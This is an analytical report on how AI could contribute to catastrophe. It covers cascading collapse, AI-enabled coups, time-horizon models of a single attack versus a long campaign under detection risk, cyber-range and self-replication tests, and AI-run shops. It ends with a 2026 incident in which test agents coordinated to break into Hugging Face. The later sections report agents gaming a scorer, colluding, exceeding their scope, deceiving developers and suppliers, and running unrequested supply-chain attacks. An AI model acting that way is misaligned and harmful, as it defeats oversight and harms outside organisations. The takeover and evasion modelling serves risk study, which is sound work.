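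Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to explain how this could happen. A small disturbance spreads through connected systems and grows as each part that fails overloads the next, as when the loss of one power station brings down a grid. Beyond some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. She applies this to economic, political and military systems, which are so closely connected that trouble in one tends to spread to the others.

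Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For example, a government will struggle to organise people during a blackout if nobody believes what it says.

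None of this requires an AI to act for long. Making a forged video is a short task, and an attack on a power grid can be a single, limited operation. Humans are behind many of the attacks, and most could be well below national scale. A developer could therefore show that a model can't cause one-off large damage without showing that it can't contribute to an accumulative catastrophe.

The damage itself has to persist, though, and the hypothesis needs more support on this point. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of disruptions to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total may be irreversible. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while people start repairing a power grid the day it fails. Disruptions add up only if they arrive faster than people can recover from them. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, disruptions remove 5 points a year and repairs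 restore 4. After fifty years, its resilience is down to 50. If repairs could restore 6 points a year, its resilience would not decline.

Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes an overall trend towards fragility. She leaves it to other research to determine where the critical thresholds lie. Without estimates of the thresholds or of the rates of damage and repair, it is hard to tell a society heading for collapse from one in temporary decline.

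Even if the collapse happened, it might not be permanent, for the same reasons that civilisation might recover from a sudden disaster. It would probably also stop many of the AI systems that helped cause it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. This assumption fits a booming economy better than a collapsing one.

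The accumulative hypothesis therefore makes a better case that civilisation could collapse than that it would stay collapsed. It also matters for one-off large damage, because the same attack can do far more harm to a society that is already fragile. An estimate of the harm one attack could do should account for how many earlier attacks the society is still recovering from.

### A few people using AI to rule

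Humans could also do the long-range planning. Anyone who seizes power today depends on soldiers to obey orders, officials to turn up for work and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could replace the people who might refuse.

They identified three main dangers. The head of a state or company could deploy AI systems loyal to one person and not to the law. Someone could secretly build such a loyalty into AI systems that other people, including the armed forces, then used. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that was exceptionally good at skills such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

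In these scenarios the human group provides the aim and the patience, and can change the plan when something goes wrong. It can divide the work into short jobs, such as searching intercepted messages for signs of dissent or writing the software for a drone. An AI system with a secret loyalty might not need a long plan either, since it could behave normally for years and then respond to an instruction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that people can do severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy.

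Some of the work would be harder to divide. An AI force that replaced an army would have to fight opponents who adapt, and a secretly loyal system would have to pass its developer's tests without revealing its loyalty. But the group could step in when its systems got stuck, so each system would have to do less alone. The time horizon of a model acting without help is therefore a poor guide to what a determined group could do with it.

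Chin and colleagues' account of control helps explain why the rest of the population might be unable to respond. In a democracy, voters limit what a government can do by threatening to remove it. A government can also limit what its people can do, for example by restricting free speech. AI that strengthens the government relative to its people increases its control and reduces theirs.

Such a regime could still end. Dictators make mistakes, quarrel with their allies and die, and regimes have fallen when their soldiers refused to fire on crowds. AI soldiers might never refuse, which would remove one of the main ways people have recovered their freedom. But the rulers would still need successors, and if they passed power to their children, the children might want something different. The rulers could also rely on AI systems to preserve the regime's goals, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman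 thought might be possible in their work on lock-in. The regime could then last much longer, but it would depend on a persistent AI.

Rule by a few humans doesn't disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, so it's reasonable not to call it lasting disempowerment. But Chin and colleagues argue that any claim about control has to specify who has it, and in this case about eight billion people would not have it. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes a dystopia that nobody can escape, whether or not its rulers are human. So even if a developer shows that a model can't take power for itself, the model could still contribute to a permanent catastrophe.

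Human rule might not last in any case. Rulers who had replaced their soldiers, police and officials with AI would have nobody else to call on if the systems stopped obeying them. The systems would then face a population that the rulers had already disarmed.

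## What a time horizon implies for one operation and for a long campaign

Comparing the length of a catastrophic task with a model's time horizon can offer reassurance. How much it offers depends on how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and on what happens when an attempt fails.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. It could attempt an operation that would take a skilled person 20 hours, about the length of one simulated network attack that evaluators have given to models. Or it could attempt a 2,000-hour campaign, roughly a year of full-time work for one person, made up of 100 such operations that must all succeed. The operation represents one-off large damage, and the campaign represents an attempt to take and hold power. This is an illustration, not a risk estimate, because nobody knows how long either task would take.

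### A constant chance of failing

The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting minutes of a skilled person's working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this fits METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve. The assumption is called a constant hazard rate, and it makes the 50% horizon *H* a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. The chance of completing a task of length *T* is

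$$p(T) = 2^{-T/H}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model that completes half of its 16-hour tasks completes a quarter of its 32-hour tasks. With a half-life of 16 hours, the 20-hour operation is 1.25 half-lives long, so its chance of success is 2^(−1.25), or about 42%. The campaign is 125 half-lives long, so its chance of success is about 2 × 10^(−38), which is zero for practical purposes.

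Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. An hour's task has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one piece or six ten-minute pieces, and multiplying 42% by itself 100 times gives the same tiny number for the campaign. This explanation assumes that the pieces fail independently and that the agent can't go back to repair a mistake. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from their errors.

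The model predicts that an AI system's 80% horizon should be about 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's data at the time, the figure was 25% (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of 50% horizons across AI models. For the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the predicted 80% horizon was 52 minutes and the measured one was about 30, though METR's confidence interval ran from 9 to 80 minutes. None of these gaps is decisive, but in each case the 80% horizon was shorter than predicted.

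The constant-hazard model fitted humans less well. People attempting METR's tasks succeeded about half the time when the tasks were 1.5 hours long. A constant hazard would predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but people still succeeded on more than 20% of them. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes. He also pointed out that the group included people of different ability, and averaging over them would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard. The same could happen with AI agents if some tasks are harder per hour than others.

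### Curves that fall more slowly

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change as a task goes on:

$$p(T) = 2^{-(T/H)^k}$$

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. If *k* is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at about 0.37. Newer models failed less often overall, but their *k* showed no clear trend.

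This changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, and that they do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than his first model implied. If *k* is 0.6, the operation in the example succeeds about 45% of the time. The campaign's chance of success rises to 3.5 in a million, about 10^32 times the constant-hazard figure.

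METR's logistic curve falls more slowly still. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% chance of success at 162 minutes and an 80% chance at 30 minutes, so (30/162)^*β* must equal one quarter, which makes the slope *β* about 0.82. This is equivalent to 0.57 per doubling of task length, which is fairly typical. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 in the same units for the models in the original paper.

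With that slope and a 16-hour horizon, the operation's chance of success is 1/(1 + 1.25^0.82), or about 45%. For the campaign, 125^0.82 is about 53, so the chance is one in 54, or just under 2%.

| Curve, with a 16-hour 50% horizon | 20-hour operation | 2,000-hour campaign as one task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 42% | 2 × 10^(−38) |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 45% | 3.5 in a million |
| Logistic, slope of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 45% | 1.9% |

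The curves give similar estimates for the operation because its length is close to the horizon, where all of them must pass through 50%. Their estimates for the campaign differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so someone could cite the constant-hazard figure to dismiss the risk of a long campaign, or the 2% figure to raise the alarm.

The 2% rests on the strong assumption that the agent becomes much more reliable after the early stages. For a 1.9% chance of completing all 100 stages, it needs an average success rate of about 96% per stage, but it would complete a standalone 20-hour task only 45% of the time. Reliability might improve that much in a software project, where an agent that has understood the code in the first week is less likely to make mistakes in the tenth. It seems less likely to in a campaign whose stages are separate operations against different targets. If the chance of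 success stayed at 45% for every stage, the chance of completing all 100 at the first try would be less than 10^(−34), even on the logistic curve.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks suggest that success falls slowly with task length, at least over a few hours. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If their chance of failing were constant from hour to hour, they would have completed about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. The mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain much of this difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. As tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the easier kinds of work, so the average falls slowly even if the chance of success at each kind falls fast.

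### Why the data can't settle the long end

No task in the set behind METR's 16-hour readings takes a person more than 30 hours. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own modelling assumptions, says that the long end of the curve is therefore "not meaningfully constrained". The campaign is more than 60 times as long as any task in that set. The set also contains few long tasks within the range it covers. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. These limits apply only to horizons measured with that set, not to the longer tasks from November 2026 that Newsroom America describes.

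Where there is data, the competing curves fit it about equally well. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit seven models better and the logistic curve fit seven others better. METR tested a range of curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on those tasks. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, with the Weibull and METR's usual logistic close behind.

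Results on very short tasks can also change what the curve predicts for very long ones. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which made them strictly better than the real ones. The fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Extending the two curves to 2,000 hours gives a success rate of about 5% for the real results and under 1% for the improved ones. Better results on short tasks would therefore make the model appear less capable of a year-long campaign, which is a good reason not to take either success rate seriously.

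One small test used tasks closer to the lengths in question. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it two software projects, a stargazing guide and a text-based adventure game, each of which it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. All five attempts at each project failed. For a 20-hour task, the logistic curve gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 16% chance of success per attempt, and the constant-hazard curve gives it 0.6%. Ten independent failures in a row would happen about 17% of the time under the logistic curve and 94% under the constant-hazard curve, which favours the constant hazard. But five attempts at the same project may well fail for the same reason. If the test is really two observations, those figures become 70% and 99%, and the test barely helps to choose between the curves.

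Long time horizons are also hard to interpret. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All the tasks in its set were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. It isn't clear whether a model with a three-year horizon could work without a manager for three years, or would need the feedback that a human employee gets. A campaign against opponents is even less like the tasks in the set than ordinary months-long work is.

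There is also reason to doubt the 16-hour figure. METR (2026) reported in June that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which under a constant hazard implies success rates from 7% to 81% for the 20-hour operation. The curves agree on the operation's success rate for a given horizon, but uncertainty about the horizon leaves a wide range of possible rates.

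### Trying again

The figures above are for a single attempt, but an agent that fails at the operation might start again. At the constant-hazard success rate of 42%, each attempt has a 58% chance of failing. If attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is 0.58^10, or about 0.4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%.

Retries help the campaign much more. Suppose the agent may make up to ten attempts at each stage, failures carry no penalty, and completed stages stay completed. Each stage then has a 99.57% chance of success, and the chance that all 100 succeed is 0.9957^100, or about 65%. The chance rises from practically zero because an error no longer ruins the work done before it, even though the model is no better and the total work is at least as long.

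This calculation also avoids most of the dispute about curves, since it uses only the success rate at 20 hours. But it holds only if the agent recognises when a stage has failed. An agent that wrongly believes it has secured a hidden server may rely on it for the next 30 stages.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters more. An agent that fails because it doesn't understand a security system will probably fail again tomorrow for the same reason. In one of its alternative models, METR let the chance of success vary from task to task around the predicted value, with a tenth of the largest possible variance, a figure it chose rather than measured. With the same variation in the example, at least one of ten attempts at the operation still succeeds 97% of the time, but the chance of completing the campaign falls from 65% to about 5%, because a small loss at each stage compounds over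 100 stages.

The real correlation may be stronger. On METR's tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, retries could help only with the third or so that had mixed results. If the model succeeded half the time on those, ten attempts would raise its average success rate only from 50% to 67%. In a campaign, a single stage that the model can't do at all blocks everything after it. If each stage had a 1% chance of being impossible for the model, retries could not raise the campaign's chance of success above 37%.

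An attacker may be able to avoid such obstacles. Someone who wants to cause one-off large damage and doesn't mind where can switch targets, and a campaign can sometimes get around a stage, for instance by paying a person to do it. Using several different models would also help. METR calculated a horizon of about 10 hours for a hypothetical agent that matched the best tested agent on each task, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warned that this figure is biased upwards, because the method picks the luckiest agent after the results are known and may count runs that cheated. This is a serious flaw in a measure of what one agent can do, but an attacker who runs many agents and needs only one to succeed also benefits from luck.

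### When a failed attempt can end the campaign

It is unrealistic to assume that an agent with opponents can retry without risk. A failed break-in can set off an alarm, and a refused payment can lead an investigator to the agent's other accounts. Suppose that after each failed attempt, defenders have a chance *d* of catching the agent and stopping it for good. Otherwise it tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

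Let *s* be the chance that the agent eventually completes a stage, and *p* its chance at any one attempt. Either it succeeds at once, or it fails, escapes and is back where it started:

$$s = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,s$$

Solving for *s* gives

$$s = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

With *p* at 42% and *d* at 1%, a stage succeeds 98.6% of the time, and the 100-stage campaign succeeds about 25% of the time (0.986^100). With *d* at 10%, a stage succeeds 87.9% of the time. That is still a good chance for a single operation, but the campaign's chance drops to about 2.5 in a million.

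| Constant hazard, 16-hour horizon | 20-hour operation | Campaign of 100 operations |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42% | 2 × 10^(−38) |
| Up to ten free attempts at each operation | Over 99% | 65% |
| Unlimited attempts, 1% risk after each failure | 99% | 25% |
| Unlimited attempts, 10% risk after each failure | 88% | 2.5 in a million |

The campaign is so sensitive to the risk of not escaping after a failure because it contains so many failures. At a success rate of 42%, an agent fails about 1.4 times for every stage it completes, or about 138 times over 100 stages, and it has to escape every time. If the risk of not escaping is 1% per failure, its chance of escaping all 138 times is about 25%.

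Changing the curve makes little difference here, but changing the horizon makes a large one. If *p* is 45%, as on the other two curves, the campaign's chance of success at a 10% risk is about 12 in a million. With a horizon of 66 hours, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the campaign succeeds about 10% of the time at the same risk. With a horizon of 5.3 hours, its chance is again practically zero. The single operation succeeds 98% of the time with the longer horizon and 44% of the time with the shorter one.

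No time-horizon test measures *d*, the chance of being caught. A model that fails one of METR's tasks doesn't alert anybody who will then try to stop it. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the benchmark, quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real work. Very few of them punish mistakes, and none involves other autonomous agents, whose competition would probably make a task harder. Taking *p* from these tasks is therefore likely to be too generous to the agent.

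The formula also favors the agent by assuming that its opponents never improve. If they halved its success rate at each attempt from the 51st stage onwards, the campaign's 25% chance of success would fall to 8%. The formula also leaves out discovery after a success. If defenders had a 1% chance of catching the agent each time it completed a stage, the 25% would fall to 9%. Discovery after a success doesn't matter for the single operation, because the damage is already done.

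On the other hand, a fixed *d* leaves out what the agent might learn. It could notice which methods set off alarms and avoid them, or lower its risk of being caught by spending more time on each attempt. Sustained adaptive action requires these skills, and a score on software tasks may be a poor guide to them.

By the same formula, the model would need a horizon of 2,000 hours for an even chance at the campaign with one attempt at each stage. That is seven doublings from 16 hours. If it could retry with a 10% risk after each failure, it would need about 206 hours. At a 1% risk it would need 26 hours, less than one doubling from 16. For the single operation at a 10% risk, a horizon of just under six hours would be enough.

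## Controlled tests of single attacks and of long-running operation

The 20-hour attack and the 2,000-hour campaign are hypothetical. Evaluators have tested models on something close to the attack, but nobody has run a test close to the campaign. The evidence on sustained action comes from tests of separate skills that a campaign would need, and from AI agents that ran small businesses, mostly in simulation.

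### Taking over a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it has about 20 machines across four subnetworks. An AI agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The designers planted a chain of weaknesses so that a full takeover is always possible.

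AISI reported in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second, finishing two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 finished three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six. The newer version also finished three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a range (a simulated network for practising attacks) focused on industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the part of that network that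 contained ordinary office systems.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with six, from 26% to 88%. The curves fitted to METR's data predict 42% to 45% for a model with a 16-hour horizon. Both results are consistent with that prediction, but also with many others. The results may also understate what the models can do, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and expected that a higher limit would have produced more successes.

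Models released since then vary widely in performance. NIST reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed significantly worse on The Last Ones than the models it was compared with. AISI built harder ranges to keep up with the best models. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and nobody planted an attack route through it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

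| Model | Simulated network | Reported in 2026 | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | May | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December | None |
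| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These are hours of computer time, so they can't be compared with the 20 human hours for The Last Ones. The agents formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is good evidence that the agents can adapt to technical obstacles over a long run, but much weaker evidence that they could adapt to opponents, because the runs didn't include any.

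### How far this is from national-scale damage

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. In the calculation of how a campaign might end, this means the chance of getting caught after a failed attempt is zero. Zero Energy's machines run automated protection software, but no human or AI security team responds to what it detects. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

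AISI made Zero Energy easier in other ways too. It disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. A router error also let the agents reach internal systems from the start, though without any login credentials. But Haigh thought the simulated network might still be more secure than many real ones.

Tests on real products suggest how difficult an attack AI systems could carry out in September. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra attack tasks against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes large improvements on its easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither Astra nor the model it was compared with solved any in the top category.

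An agent that completes either of AISI's ranges controls the network of one small, imaginary company and hasn't damaged anything. To cause something like the national payment outage, it would have to get into an organisation that the whole country depends on, avoid or outpace the security staff, and then break the system so badly that backups and rival providers couldn't make up for it. AISI's exercises test none of these steps. Some of them may be quick, since an administrator can delete a great deal of data in a few minutes. Getting past a security team that is actively looking for the agent may be hard even if it takes only a few hours.

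An attacker could also try to cause national-scale damage by attacking many ordinary companies at once. At $168 each, a thousand successful runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's would cost about $168,000 in computing. Cost would therefore do little to stop anyone who had the model without its safeguards. This assumes that real companies are as easy to attack as the simulated one, which is a large assumption that the ranges can't test.

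### Simulated attacks on shared software

A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people install, so one intrusion can reach every organisation that uses that software. Such an attack is therefore one of the more plausible ways for a short operation to cause very large damage.

In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which some OpenAI models carried out supply chain attacks without being asked. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

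These percentages depend on both the model's ability to attack and its willingness to do so. In a run without an attack, the model may never have tried, so a criminal who ordered Astra to attack might see a higher success rate. However, AISI's main reservation was that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Of the attack tests, this one comes closest to sustained adaptive action, because the agent responded to resistance. But the simulations measured whether the attack was completed, not how much harm would have followed. That would depend on how many organisations installed the corrupted software before anyone noticed, and on what the software did to them.

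### The component skills of self-replication

The tests most relevant to sustained action concern self-replication, which an AI population would need to be able to do to survive outside its developer's control. Evaluators can't responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it survives, so they test parts of the process separately. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, covers obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files out of a secure system, getting the copy to run on a new machine, and keeping it running there.

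AISI's best-known result is that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tests used simplified tasks. AISI cautioned that real replication would require a model to do several of these tasks in sequence without anyone noticing, which models did not yet seem able to do. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that AISI had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models AISI tested had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously.

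If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of RepliBench's four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Even this figure assumes that "keeping the copy running" is a task with an end, which it wouldn't be for a real population.

The average can also hide which parts are difficult. In the first RepliBench results, models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The second weakness matters most for lasting control, because an agent that can spread but can't persist has to keep starting again. These results are a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra could do, because they are more than a year old and models have since improved a great deal at related technical work. Still, passing separate tests does not show that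 a model could survive against opposition.

### Businesses that AI agents ran for months

Running a small shop is harmless, but it resembles holding power in that each day's work is easy and the difficulty is in doing it day after day without losing track. Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee for months of simulated time.

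The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average. The one person who tried the task ended with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed, and Claude finished its worst run with less money than it started with.

The collapse began with a small error. The agent believed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it, when it could have waited for the delivery or checked the date. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, and the agent, which was by then no longer trying to sell drinks, treated this as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

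Backlund and Petersson found that agents rarely recovered once they had started to go wrong in this way. They found no clear link between the collapses and the point at which the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone might not have helped. The chance to retry without penalty might not have helped either, because the agent had misjudged what was wrong.

By early 2026, models were doing considerably better. Andon Labs had released Vending-Bench 2, a harder version in which the business runs for a simulated year and some suppliers try to cheat the agent. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 set a new record, turning $500 into about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs also found that it lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it didn't pay. The earnings are good evidence that a model could pursue one aim coherently over a simulated year, though Andon Labs estimated that a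 good strategy would have earned about $63,000.

The results from real shops were worse, but they came from older models. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. But when Andon Labs and Anthropic set up a similar shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock, including a games console.

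The newspaper's machine is more relevant to lasting control because the people around it were trying to make it fail. They were only amusing themselves and needed no technical skill, and a government that wanted its power grid back would try much harder. However, the agent in the shop was built to help customers, and an AI system trying to keep power might be harder to persuade, so the comparison may exaggerate how easy resistance would be.

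Average profit is also the wrong measure of whether agents could hold power, since a single collapse could end their rule. The most useful information would be how their worst runs end and whether other copies can rescue a run that is going wrong. The vending tests provide some evidence about the worst runs but almost none about rescue by other copies.

### A review of the evidence on loss of control

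In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the review that comes closest to covering this whole side. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation, persuasion and autonomous replication. They defined loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They concentrated on systems that seek power and left out gradual loss of control.

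Three of the authors independently rated each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on three points: whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. A study with any insufficient rating counted as "speculative". If most of a study's ratings were doubtful, its finding was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. A finding could be "highly" plausible or implausible only if most of the ratings were reasonable.

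Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property. They graded six of the eight properties weakly plausible and described the overall evidence on loss of control the same way. They graded situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and the situation it is in, weakly implausible, though this grade changed when they scored the studies more generously. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world.

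The review graded only one property, autonomous replication, as speculative. It found just two studies, one with weak evidence that models could replicate and the other with weak evidence that they couldn't. Under the review's rules, an even split counts as speculative, so one more study could change the grade.

The grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely". A grade could rise from weakly to highly plausible if the same experiments gave the same results in more realistic conditions, even if the models were no more dangerous than before. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight properties into one estimate because nobody has a tested model of how the properties would together cause a loss of control.

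The review's bigger limitation is its age. The search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models tested date from mid-2025 at the latest, well before any model completed The Last Ones. The review is a careful account of how little those experiments could establish, but it can't show that the models of late 2026 lack the abilities in question.

The grades may be too generous even for the older models, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than experiments in which nothing happened. But Uuk and colleagues also argue that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, in which case the evidence would stay weak even if the danger were real.

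### Which kind of catastrophe the tests measure better

The tests measure the abilities behind one-off damage much better than those behind lasting disempowerment. AISI can give several models the same simulated attack, repeat it ten times, and count how often they take over the network. The test has a clear end and resembles at least part of a real operation. For sustained adaptive action, evaluators have only scores on separate replication skills and trials of AI-run shops, where most customers were not hostile. No published test has required a group of agents to keep control of anything for months against people determined to take it back.

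This advantage is limited because the ranges measure intrusion into computer networks, which is only one route to one-off damage, and they stop before any damage begins. A developer can use them to show that a model fails at a known kind of attack, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy, but a model's success doesn't show how many people an attack would hurt.

The lack of good tests of long-running operation is also weak grounds for reassurance. Uuk and colleagues warn that evidence for loss of control may always look less mature than evidence for risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is similar. A simulated break-in takes a day or two to run, whereas a realistic contest for control could take months and would need skilled people to play the opposition. AISI says it will add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, which would make them better tests of single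 attacks. If the agents also had to keep their access after the defenders found them, the ranges would provide some of the first direct evidence on sustained adaptive action.

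## What AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked real people and organisations outside the tests. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, these targets had real defenders, and they had not agreed to let the agents in. The incidents are therefore evidence about how long agents keep going under those conditions and what stops them.

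### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its runs of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Some agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of these agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

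Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started leaving messages on a server that supplied software to all the agents, and others soon found the messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

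The agents were trying to fool the program that scored them. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they believed the scorer would also check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set this up, so the agents could have passed by handing in the strings. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped data stored there would show how the scorer worked.

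On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Early the next morning, agents got Hugging Face's servers to release private data, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on them. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

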